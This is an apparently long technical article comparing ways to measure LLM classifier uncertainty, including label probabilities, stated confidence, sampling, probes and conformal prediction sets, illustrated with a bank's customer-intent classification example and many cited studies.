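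The label probability picked out errors better than the stated percentage in all eleven models, but the gap varied widely. For Gemma 4 E4B, the AUROC was 0.787 with the label probability and 0.748 with the stated percentage, a gap of only 0.04. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the gap was 0.26, because that model's stated percentages were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.531).

The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than its label probability. Cook and Song found the reverse for the same model, with an AUROC of 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.772 for label probability. The two studies used different datasets and prompts, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible. Their disagreement is a good reason to test both scores on one's own data.

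Choosing among the token-probability scores matters less, since most of the differences are too small to separate statistically. Two details are worth knowing:

- The accuracy cost of one-token codes depends on the model. In plain text, codes cost Gemma 4 31B less than a point, but they cost Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E2B about nine.
- Plain length normalization can go badly wrong when the label sits inside JSON. It cut Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 0.715 to 0.508. Normalizing over branching points only kept it at 0.713.

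The verbal scale had the lowest average ECE of all the methods and one of the lower AUROCs. Cook and Song attribute its weak discrimination to its five steps, which give many labels the same score. Someone choosing a method by ECE would have picked this scale and found fewer errors than with a method that had a higher AUROC.

Sampling did worst, and the results for Gemma 4 31B show why. Its accuracy was 0.801 and its ECE was 0.192, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average label probability was about 0.99. Ten draws from such a distribution nearly always agree, so sampling had an AUROC of only 0.515. The probabilities still varied a little from message to message, and using them directly as the score gave an AUROC of 0.763. The two Qwen 3.5 models had less extreme probabilities, and with them sampling reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67 and beat the stated percentage. Cook and Song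 tried only one temperature, 0.5, and a higher one might have helped.

### Jev and the open models

Cook and Song also ran Jev on the five datasets. No open model beat it on accuracy and discrimination together, though several came close:

| Model and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 4 31B, label names in JSON | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one-token codes in JSON | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.196 |
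| Gemma 4 31B, verbal scale after the label | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.107 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, label names | 0.750 | 0.802 | 0.107 |

The open models have a small unfair advantage here. Cook and Song picked these rows as the best of several hundred combinations of model and method, using the same data they report, so some of the lead these rows have over the other combinations is luck.

Deußer and colleagues, who work outside TypeSafe AI, tested Jev's confidence more directly on a wider range of tasks. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the more confident half. Together with overall accuracy, this gives the share of errors that fall in the less confident half, which is what a reviewer would find by checking that half:

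| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, confident half | Errors in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Jev | 79.7% | 96.3% | 91% |
| Banking77 | Qwen3.8-27B | 77.4% | 94.5% | 88% |
| ANLI | Jev | 73.9% | 86.9% | 75% |
| ANLI | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% | 88.0% | 77% |
| ANLI | Gemma 4 E4B | 53.9% | 63.2% | 60% |
| Emotion | Jev | 58.5% | 73.3% | 68% |

On Banking77, checking half of the 3,076 messages would find about 570 of Jev's roughly 620 errors. An ordinary 27-billion-parameter model with one-token codes does nearly as well, so a bank that can run one has no strong reason to prefer Jev for this.

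The other two datasets are harder. The task in ANLI is to judge whether one text follows from another, and crowdworkers wrote the examples to fool models. Gemma 4 E4B had one of the better AUROCs in Cook and Song's tests, but its confidence was a poor guide to its errors on ANLI, where checking the least confident half of its answers would find only 60% of them. The Emotion labels come from hashtags and are noisy, so some of Jev's confident "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels.

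All of these figures may overstate performance somewhat, because the datasets are public and the models may have seen them in training. Deußer and colleagues found a sign of this in Jev. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Jev did better on calculation-heavy subjects than on the rest (94.3% against 91.3%), although it can't write out a calculation. Both open models did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw the questions in training, but they can't confirm this without its training data.

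### Social science, clinical text and moderation

Farr and colleagues had found much the same order in 2024. They tested five scores on three tasks: detecting the stance of a tweet, the ideology of a political text and the framing of news about gun violence. Their measure is the average share of errors found over all review budgets, so 50 is chance. Averaged over the three tasks, the results were:

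| Score | GPT-4o | Flan-UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-model ensemble | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Log-probability margin | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Top label's probability | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Verbal scale | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Stated percentage | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 55.0 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence percentages picked out its errors nearly as well as its margin did, while the two smaller models' percentages did little better than chance. Asking a strong model for its confidence may therefore be worthwhile when its probabilities are hidden. But newer, capable models still show a gap between stated confidence and margin, as Gemma 4 31B does in Cook and Song's tests.

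The top label's probability did surprisingly badly. On the ideology task with GPT-4o, it scored 42.4, worse than random checking. Farr and colleagues used the raw probability without rescaling it over the permitted labels. They noticed that GPT-4o often gave the label token a low probability even on texts that seemed easy for it to classify, perhaps because other ways to begin the answer took some of the probability. The margin avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the top two labels' probabilities. Rescaling should also fix most of it.

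The ensemble's best-known result comes from stance detection with Flan-UL2, where checking the least certain 20% of labels found about half of the errors. The ensemble scored 73.2 on this task, which, given the model's accuracy of 75.6%, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the margin alone. But averaged over all nine combinations of model and task, the ensemble scored only 2.6 points higher than the margin and needed three times as many model calls.

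The order is the same in clinical text. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues had six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters choose among seven diagnoses for published case reports. The average AUROC for spotting errors was 0.760 for the label probability, 0.695 for stated confidence, 0.694 for agreement among eight versions of the prompt, and 0.584 for repeated sampling. The models averaged only 46% accuracy when they picked from a list of options, so these AUROCs may not carry over to a better classifier.

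The paper's own method reached an AUROC of 0.923. The language model writes imaginary case descriptions for each diagnosis. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measures how closely the real case resembles them, and the method picks the diagnosis with the closest descriptions. But this is a different classifier, with 96.0% accuracy and different errors to detect, so its AUROC isn't comparable with the others. The method can also take 15 seconds or more per patient.

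Sharma and colleagues test a much simpler method, which compares embeddings directly and uses a labelled 20% of the cases for calibration. With one of the six models, it reached an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.950, compared with an AUROC of 0.922 for the simulation method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the embeddings, so when some labelled data is available, this kind of classifier is worth trying before a more elaborate one.

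In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason before they label on two yes-or-no tasks: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. They set each score's threshold so that the filter would wrongly flag at most 1% of acceptable texts, then measured how many bad ones it caught. The label probability caught far more than stated confidence, which caught none on several datasets. This test measures how well a score separates bad texts from good ones, not how well it separates wrong labels from right ones.

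Reasoning improved accuracy but made the label probability less useful at this threshold. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. To find out why, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the label probability. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. By the end, the reasoning already implies a label, so wrong labels get probabilities as extreme as right ones. Reasoning made stated confidence modestly more useful, but it was not very useful to begin with. Combining the label probabilities from both modes kept most of the accuracy gained by reasoning, as well as the better detection of unsafe texts that came from answering directly.

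### Probes for models that judge

Probes might be expected to beat all of these scores, because they can use everything in the hidden state. On discrimination, the results for model judges are modest. Radharapu and colleagues tested their probes on JudgeBench, a set of 620 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other isn't. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Averaged over seven judge models, the AUROCs were:

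| Score | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.62 | 0.52–0.71 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.47–0.69 |
| Average token probability | 0.52 | 0.43–0.64 |

With only 620 items, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The probe's clear benefit was in calibration. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, expected calibration error was 0.077 with the probe and 0.145 with stated confidence.

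These probes were trained on other datasets, and one trained on a bank's own checked messages might do better. Still, a bank that can read hidden states can also read label probabilities, which need no training. A probe is easier to justify when the model has to reason before answering, because that makes the label probability a weaker signal of errors, or when the application needs calibrated values.

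### Why hedging won on MMLU-Pro

Tao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Averaged over their 80 models, the hedging score outperformed the token-probability score, and its AUROC was about 10% higher than the next best method's. Their experiment differed from Cook and Song's in several ways, and other studies let us test most of these differences as possible explanations.

**Averaging over the whole response.** Tao and colleagues' token-probability score covered the whole response, including the explanation before the answer, so the answer itself has little effect on the score. Suppose a response has 99 tokens of explanation, each with a probability of 0.9, followed by the answer letter. If the model gives the letter a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.901. If it gives the letter only 0.5, the score is 0.895. Slightly less predictable wording in the explanation would change the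 score more than this drop in the letter's probability.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides the best test, because it also uses MMLU-Pro but takes the probability of the option letter as the score. Four models answered without reasoning on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The letter's probability had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the confidence percentage the models stated. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence in more than 98% of its answers.

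**Written reasoning.** Tao and colleagues' models wrote a short explanation before giving the letter, so reading only the letter's probability might not have fully fixed the token-probability score. The moderation results suggest that the explanation would have made that probability more extreme and less useful. The models that Kumaran and Cook and Song tested didn't reason, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of averaging.

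The second model used to score the hedges tended to rate badly formatted responses as uncertain. This inflated the AUROCs of the smallest models and so raised the overall average. Bad formatting is a less convincing explanation for the AUROCs of larger models, which usually follow the format.

**Knowledge or ambiguity.** Which score picks out errors best depends little on whether a task tests knowledge and reasoning, as MMLU-Pro does, or mostly involves ambiguous texts, as classification does. Tao and colleagues found higher AUROCs in subjects that need reasoning than in those that need facts, but the pattern was the same for all three scores. The answer letter's probability beat stated confidence on Kumaran's factual questions, and the label probability did the same on Cook and Song's texts.

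The averaging therefore looks like the main cause, and reasoning probably contributes. None of these experiments tested this directly by scoring hedging and the answer letter's probability on the same responses. A bare label contains no hedges, so a bank could use the hedging score only if it paid for an explanation with every label and a second model to read it.

Studies also disagree because an answer's probability depends on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its probability. In free-text question answering, the token score had an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it beat the token score only after the bare question.

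The effect was much smaller when the models chose from listed options, as they do in classification. In that setting, the AUROC gap shifted by 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed. It is still safest to read a label's probability under the same prompt that produced the label.

Kumaran's experiment also suggests why stated confidence is weak at picking out errors. After each model had answered and rated its confidence, he showed it the answer again and let it commit to the answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For the letter's probability, the difference was only 0.02. Stated confidence seems to reflect how likely the model is to commit to an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

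### What to choose

With an open-weight model, the probability of the full label name is the best starting point. One-token codes are faster, and a large model may lose little accuracy with them. Codes also suit a service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, provided it returns the probabilities of at least the top two labels. If codes lower accuracy too much, P(True) works with ordinary label names but requires a second call.

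If the service returns only text, the user should ask for a percentage after the label and expect to miss more errors. If the percentages are nearly all the same, sampling is worth trying on the checked sample, preferably at a temperature above 0.5. A user who can choose the model might do better with one that returns probabilities, which raises AUROC by about 0.1 on average.

A model that reasons before answering needs to be tested separately. If the user can turn reasoning off, running the model again without it gives a second label probability to combine with the first.

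The values below come from different tasks and models, so small differences between rows mean little. The ensemble's range is converted from Farr and colleagues' results for two models on stance detection, the task where the ensemble did best.

| Access | Score | Cost per message | AUROC to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Full label names | 1 call plus short extra steps | About 0.76 |
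| Token probabilities, high volume | One-token codes | 1 step | About 0.76, with 3 to 6 points less accuracy on average |
| A few token probabilities | P(True) | 2 calls | About 0.74 |
| Token probabilities from three models | Sum of log-probability margins | 3 calls | 0.78–0.81 at best |
| Jev | Returned probabilities | 1 request, about 3 US cents per thousand | About 0.80 |
| Hidden states and checked labels | Probe | 1 call, after training | 0.52–0.71 for judges that reason |
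| Text only | Percentage after the label | 1 call | About 0.66 |
| Text only | Verbal scale after the label | 1 call | About 0.64 |
| Text only | Repeated sampling | 10 calls | About 0.57 |

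## Prediction sets as a measure of uncertainty

All the scores compared so far attach a number to one label, and users can only learn how reliable that number is by testing it. Conformal prediction turns the same label probabilities into a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For the customer whose top-up disappeared, the set might contain *reverted top-up* and *failed top-up*. Harder messages should get larger sets, so set size can also serve as an uncertainty score.

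### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the model as it is. It needs a calibration set, a sample of correctly labelled messages that the bank hasn't used to train the model or choose the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Run the classifier on the *n* calibration messages and score each one by how little probability its right label received: s = 1 − p(right label).
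3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the *k*-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new message, put every label whose own score, 1 − p(label), is no higher than the cut-off into the set.

The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes one minus the probability as a common score for classifiers, but the procedure also works with other scores.

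Suppose the bank has 99 calibration messages and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18. A message with label probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets two labels, and a message with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets only the first.

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration messages and the new message are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same stream. Under this assumption, the new message's score for its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the right label is in the set.

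This argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model has the same guarantee but produces larger sets. Papers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage", but this is unrelated to a classifier's coverage, so "set coverage" is a safer name.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, and some samples give a cut-off that is too strict. The standard deviation of set coverage across samples is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration messages and about 1 point with 999.

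### Set size and accuracy

The early evidence on set size comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B on four-option exam questions from 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged the option probabilities over ten prompts, then calibrated on half of each subject's questions at an error rate of 10% and tested on the other half. They repeated this for 100 random splits. Sets were largest on average for hard subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry, and smaller for easier ones such as marketing. Within each subject, accuracy also fell as set size rose.

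In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) used set size to compare models. They turned five tasks into multiple-choice questions, with 10,000 questions per task, and used half of each task's questions for calibration. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never the correct answer. The main comparison covered eleven models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main finding was that more accurate models could be less certain.

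The published set sizes average two scores. One is the simple score above. The other, called adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of a label and every label ranked above it, so probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 give scores of 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00. Separating the two changes the picture for the four pairs of models that Ye and colleagues highlight. In each cell, the more accurate model comes first:

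| Task | Models | Accuracy | Set size, simple score | Set size, adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 |
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 |
| Choosing a reply | InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, 3.55 |
| Choosing a summary | InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, 3.91 |

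With the simple score, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four pairs. The adaptive score also gave Qwen-14B a set coverage of 99.2% on commonsense inference, compared with 94.9% for Yi-6B. Some of Qwen-14B's extra labels therefore added coverage beyond the required level.

When Ye and colleagues removed the two options that were never right, the more accurate model had the smaller sets in all four pairs, even when averaged over both scores. Smaller reversals remained. On exam questions, for example, Mistral-7B was 3 points more accurate than Yi-6B but had slightly larger sets (2.48 against 2.41). But the large reversals seem to come mostly from the choice of score and options.

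Later studies found the more usual pattern, in which better models produce smaller sets. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports this for models compared at the same coverage, and *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports a strong inverse link between accuracy and set size in models that take both images and text. This is expected because a model that is often wrong has to list more labels to include the right one 90% of the time. Average set size therefore adds little information beyond accuracy when comparing models.

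Set size also depends on which options the user offers. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applied Ye and colleagues' method to medical exam questions. Accuracy was again lower when sets were larger, but adding an option to abstain generally enlarged the sets more than deleting information needed to answer the question did. A bank that adds an "other" label can therefore expect its set sizes to change even if the messages stay the same.

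### Ranking messages by set size

For finding wrong labels, what matters is whether set size separates one model's errors from its correct answers. Ye and colleagues checked this for InternLM-7B on exam questions, using the simple score:

| Labels in set | Accuracy of top label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 40.1% |
| 5 | 31.5% |
| 6 | 13.4% |

So set size identifies errors, but only coarsely. In the bank example, a set of one label means that the runner-up's probability is below 0.18. The user already had that probability, and set size doesn't distinguish a runner-up at 0.17 from one at 0.01.

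In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) compared set size with the top label's probability as measures of uncertainty on four image datasets. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy of the rest. On three datasets, the top label's probability did better than set size at all three error rates they tried (1%, 5% and 10%). On the fourth, set size at the 10% error rate did slightly better, with 87.1% against 86.9%.

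The problem is worst for accurate models. If a model is right more than 90% of the time and usually confident when it is right, then with an allowed error rate of 10%, the sets may include only labels with a probability above, for example, 0.7. No set can then contain two labels, and the top-up message, with a top probability of 0.60, would get an empty set.

An empty set is a warning, but software often fills it. Ye and colleagues put the top label into every empty set, and Chau and colleagues do the same in their main results. The effect is visible in Qwen-14B's results on a reading comprehension task, where it was 91.5% accurate and had an average set size of 1.00. It made about 420 errors on 5,000 test questions, but at most about 25 of its prediction sets can have had more than one label, so nearly all the errors were in sets of one.

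The user can keep the empty sets and review those inputs first, or choose a lower error rate, which makes the sets larger. On one of Chau and colleagues' datasets, lowering the error rate from 10% to 1% raised the average accuracy on the images kept from 91.4% to 96.0%, though using the top label's probability instead was still better, at 96.7%.

### Prediction sets for text classification

The closest test to the running example comes from den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*. Their system acts on the label if the set contains only one, asks the customer a clarifying question if it contains a few, and rejects the message as too ambiguous if it contains too many. They used it with BERT, fine-tuned on Banking77, and with a similar model on a Dutch bank's own messages:

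| | Banking77 | Dutch bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen error rate | 3% | 10% |
| Set coverage (messages not rejected) | 98% | 91% |
| Sets with one label | 73% | 25% |
| Average intents in a clarifying question | 2.84 | 3.46 |
| Messages rejected | 4% | 11% |

Always offering the five most likely intents also reached 98% on Banking77, but would make every customer answer a question. The Dutch results show the risk of relying on public datasets, since only a quarter of those messages got a single label even when a higher error rate was allowed.

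These results show that the sets are useful to customers, but they don't measure how well set size ranks errors. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *The Ghost Annotator*, using four content-moderation datasets, but they use the scores used to build the sets instead of set size. Four open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters were less certain about texts on which human annotators disagreed. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones.

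The prompt affects set size too. *CAOS* (2026) covers text classification with a single worked example in the prompt. The sets meet the guarantee whichever example is used, but their sizes vary widely with the example. A bank should therefore fix its prompt before calibrating, and recalibrate if it changes the prompt.

Prediction sets can also be built when a service returns only text. Ye and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and used each option's frequency to estimate its probability. For Qwen-72B, this gave an average set size of 2.43, close to the 2.33 from the model's actual probabilities, but generating 50 answers per message is expensive. Sampling may be the only option for some reasoning models, since Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't provide their token probabilities.

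### What the average hides

The guarantee holds on average over all messages. Suppose one message in ten is about a top-up, and those messages are hard, so their right label often has a probability below 0.18. Their sets contain the right label 63% of the time, while the sets for other messages contain it 93% of the time. Overall set coverage is

0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.90,

exactly as promised. But more than a third of the customers with a top-up problem get a list without the right label. In principle it could be all of them, since sets that always failed on this tenth of the messages and never failed on the rest would also reach 90%. An average Banking77 intent makes up only about 1% of the messages, so an overall check could easily miss the failure of a whole intent.

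*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that on a dataset of skin images, prediction sets met the overall guarantee but contained the right label too rarely for melanoma and every other class except harmless moles.

Vellore and Jha (2026) found the same problem in text classification in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small model, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and built the sets from distances between hidden states. Overall set coverage looked close to its target. But the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose right answer was "false", and set coverage for that class was far below the target.

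### Separate cut-offs for classes and groups

The direct remedy is to compute a cut-off for each label from the calibration messages with that label. If label *c* has n_c such messages, its cut-off is the k_c-th smallest of their scores, where

k_c = ⌈(n_c + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The set includes each label whose score is no higher than that label's cut-off. Suppose this gives minimum probabilities of 0.40 for *reverted top-up*, 0.35 for *failed top-up* and 0.10 for *pending top-up*, which the model tends to give too low a probability. A message with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 then gets a set containing *reverted top-up* and *pending top-up*, although *failed top-up* is more likely than *pending top-up*. The advantage of separate cut-offs is that the guarantee now holds for each label, so among messages that really are about a pending top-up, at least 90% of sets should include that label.

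This takes far more labelled data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) sets the cut-off to infinity when k_c is larger than n_c, which puts the label into every set. Avoiding this requires a minimum number of messages for each intent:

| Error rate | Minimum per intent | Minimum for 77 intents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 693 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,463 |
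| 1% | 99 | 7,623 |

The totals hold only if the bank can collect the same number of examples for every intent. If it sampled messages at random, it would need about 4,500 to get nine examples of an intent that makes up 0.2% of messages. Nine is also a bare minimum, because the cut-off is then the highest of the nine scores. With so few examples, the standard deviation of set coverage for that intent is about 9 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that such noisy cut-offs often make the sets too large.

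One compromise that needs less data is to cluster labels whose scores have similar distributions and compute a shared cut-off for each cluster. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that a label with too few messages to join a cluster gets the cut-off computed from all messages, so the rarest labels lose the extra protection.

The other, from *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026), guarantees the average of the labels' coverages, counting each label equally however rare it is. If the two groups in the bank example were labels, this average would be (0.63 + 0.93) ÷ 2 = 0.78, well below 90%, so the method would have to include more labels in the sets. A label's coverage can still be below 90% if other labels' coverages are high enough to make up for it.

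The same calculation works for groups of messages, such as those in one language or with the same predicted label, if the bank can tell which group a new message belongs to without knowing its right label. Each group needs its own calibration data, so covering every combination of two languages and 77 intents takes 154 cut-offs and at least 1,386 messages at an error rate of 10%. Splitting messages into smaller groups still does not give a guarantee for every individual message, which *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes as unattainable without further assumptions.

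Separate cut-offs only partly solved Vellore and Jha's problem. The sets' coverage of "false" answers rose substantially but stayed below target at low error rates. If the shortfall is larger than chance would explain, it suggests that the calibration and test items weren't exchangeable.

### When the data shift

Suppose a service outage raises the share of top-up messages from one in ten to four in ten. Even if the messages within each group stay the same, set coverage falls to 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.93 = 0.81. Cut-offs computed separately for the two groups would prevent this drop, because only the mix has changed, but they would not protect against a new app that leads customers to describe top-ups in unfamiliar words.

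Kumar and colleagues tested a larger shift by calibrating on one exam subject and evaluating on another. With cut-offs from high school computer science, the prediction sets contained the correct answer for only about 83% of business ethics questions. This coverage dropped less between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Longer sets aren't a reliable sign that a shift has happened. Chau and colleagues mixed familiar images with images from another dataset and tried to tell them apart by set size. At an error rate of 10%, set size had an AUROC of 0.50, because every set contained exactly one label once they had filled the empty sets. The top label's probability had an AUROC of 0.86. If customers start asking about a service that has no intent among the labels, no prediction set can contain the right label.

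### Why one label is not proof

The 90% guarantee covers sets of all sizes together, so the label in a single-label set can be less than 90% likely to be right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages get one label, and 400 of those labels are right. If the other 500 messages get longer sets that all contain the right label, then 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right label and the guarantee holds, even though one in five of the single labels is wrong.

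InternLM-7B had similar results on exam questions, where its single-label sets were right only 80.4% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found that single-label sets were close to 90% accurate in most subjects, so the gap depends on the model and the data.

A prediction set also contains a single label when the model is confident but wrong. The procedure uses only the model's probabilities, so a wrong label with a probability of 0.97 gives a set that looks the same as one for a correct label with that probability. A bank that wants to act on single-label sets without review should therefore check a separate sample of them to measure their error rate.

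## From uncertain items to unreliable regions

Uncertainty scores and prediction sets flag messages one at a time. A bank deciding what to fix needs a broader finding, such as "the model is unreliable on messages about card delivery". Getting there takes five steps:

1. Sort all the messages into groups, using only information that is available before anyone checks a label.
2. Compare the groups' average uncertainty and pick the most uncertain ones that are large enough to matter.
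3. Draw a random sample from each of those groups and another from the remaining messages. Have staff label both without seeing the model's answers.
4. Estimate the error rate in each sample, with an interval.
5. Test any group that looks bad again, on new messages.

The samples in step 3 have to be random within each group, or the error rates will be biased.

There are four common ways to form the groups:

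- **Predicted label.** Every message has one, so this takes no extra work. It shows which labels to distrust, but not what the model confuses them with.
- **Top two labels.** This shows which labels the model confuses. The 77 intents make 2,926 possible pairs, but most pairs will have few messages or none, so the bank can start with the largest.
- **Topic or source.** The bank may know which app, language or week a message came from. This can reveal a bad source, such as a faulty speech-to-text system, but only if someone recorded the relevant category.
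- **Clusters of text embeddings.** A clustering program puts texts with similar meanings together, and a person reads a few from each cluster to name it. This can find groups that nobody thought to record.

*AIA²* (2026) clusters texts on their embeddings joined with their label probabilities, using a weight to set how much the probabilities count. The probabilities add information about how the model behaves, but without the embeddings, unrelated texts can end up in the same cluster.

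### A worked example

Suppose the bank has classified 2,000 messages. In 120 of them, the model's top two labels are *card arrival* and *card delivery estimate*, and neither is far ahead. A typical message in this group has probabilities of 0.48 and 0.44 for these two and 0.08 for a third label, which gives an entropy of 0.92, far above the average for the other messages. Staff check 30 of the 120 and 100 of the rest:

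| Group | Messages | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between the two delivery intents | 120 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |
| All other messages | 1,880 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4–15% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" one. For an error rate *p* in *n* checked labels, with z = 1.96, it is

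(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Even with only 30 checked labels, the error rate is clearly higher in the region than elsewhere. Scaling up the two rates gives about 48 wrong labels in the region and 150 elsewhere, so 6% of the messages account for roughly a quarter of the errors.

But the result doesn't yet support the claim that the model is unreliable on "messages about card delivery". Suppose 400 messages are about delivery, and the model is wrong on 8% of the 280 outside the region. The error rate for the whole topic is then about 18%, less than half the rate in the region. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes the same problem with automatic methods. Even when a model does badly on the group these methods find, it often does no worse than usual on all the texts that fit the group's description. The bank should either describe the region narrowly or sample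 from all the messages that fit the broader name.

### Some regions look bad by chance

Checking many regions and reporting the worst biases the measured error rate, but picking a region by its entropy does not, because that choice is made before anyone looks at the correct labels.

Suppose all 77 predicted intents had the same true error rate of 20%, and staff checked 30 messages from each. For any one intent, the chance of finding 12 or more errors is about 1%. But the chance that at least one of the 77 has that many is 52%, and that intent would appear to have an error rate of 40% or more even though its true rate is 20%.

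One remedy is to require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of groups, so with 77 groups it would require 15 errors out of 30. The other remedy is to check a fresh sample from the intent that looked unreliable. If the first result was luck, the new sample will have about 6 errors on average. The bank has to keep the group's definition unchanged, including any entropy threshold or cluster boundary, so that the second test covers the same region.

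### The same score works better in some regions

Regions also differ in how well uncertainty picks out the errors within them. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, measured this on the 14 subject groups of MMLU-Pro. They recorded the entropy of each model's answer and computed its AUROC for detecting errors in each subject:

| Subject | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
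|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Psychology | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| All 14 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

For Phi-4, entropy was fairly useful in biology and no better than chance in law. Each model's best and worst subjects were 16 to 23 points apart, which is too large a gap to be due to chance with several hundred questions per subject.

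Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy works for questions that test knowledge but not for those that require reasoning, citing AUROCs of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics. But those are Phi-4's results, and Qwen 72B reached 0.73 on mathematics. When they split the questions by whether another language model rated them as needing complex reasoning, the AUROCs differed by only 3 to 7 points. Reasoning therefore explains little of the variation between subjects, unless the other model's ratings were very noisy.

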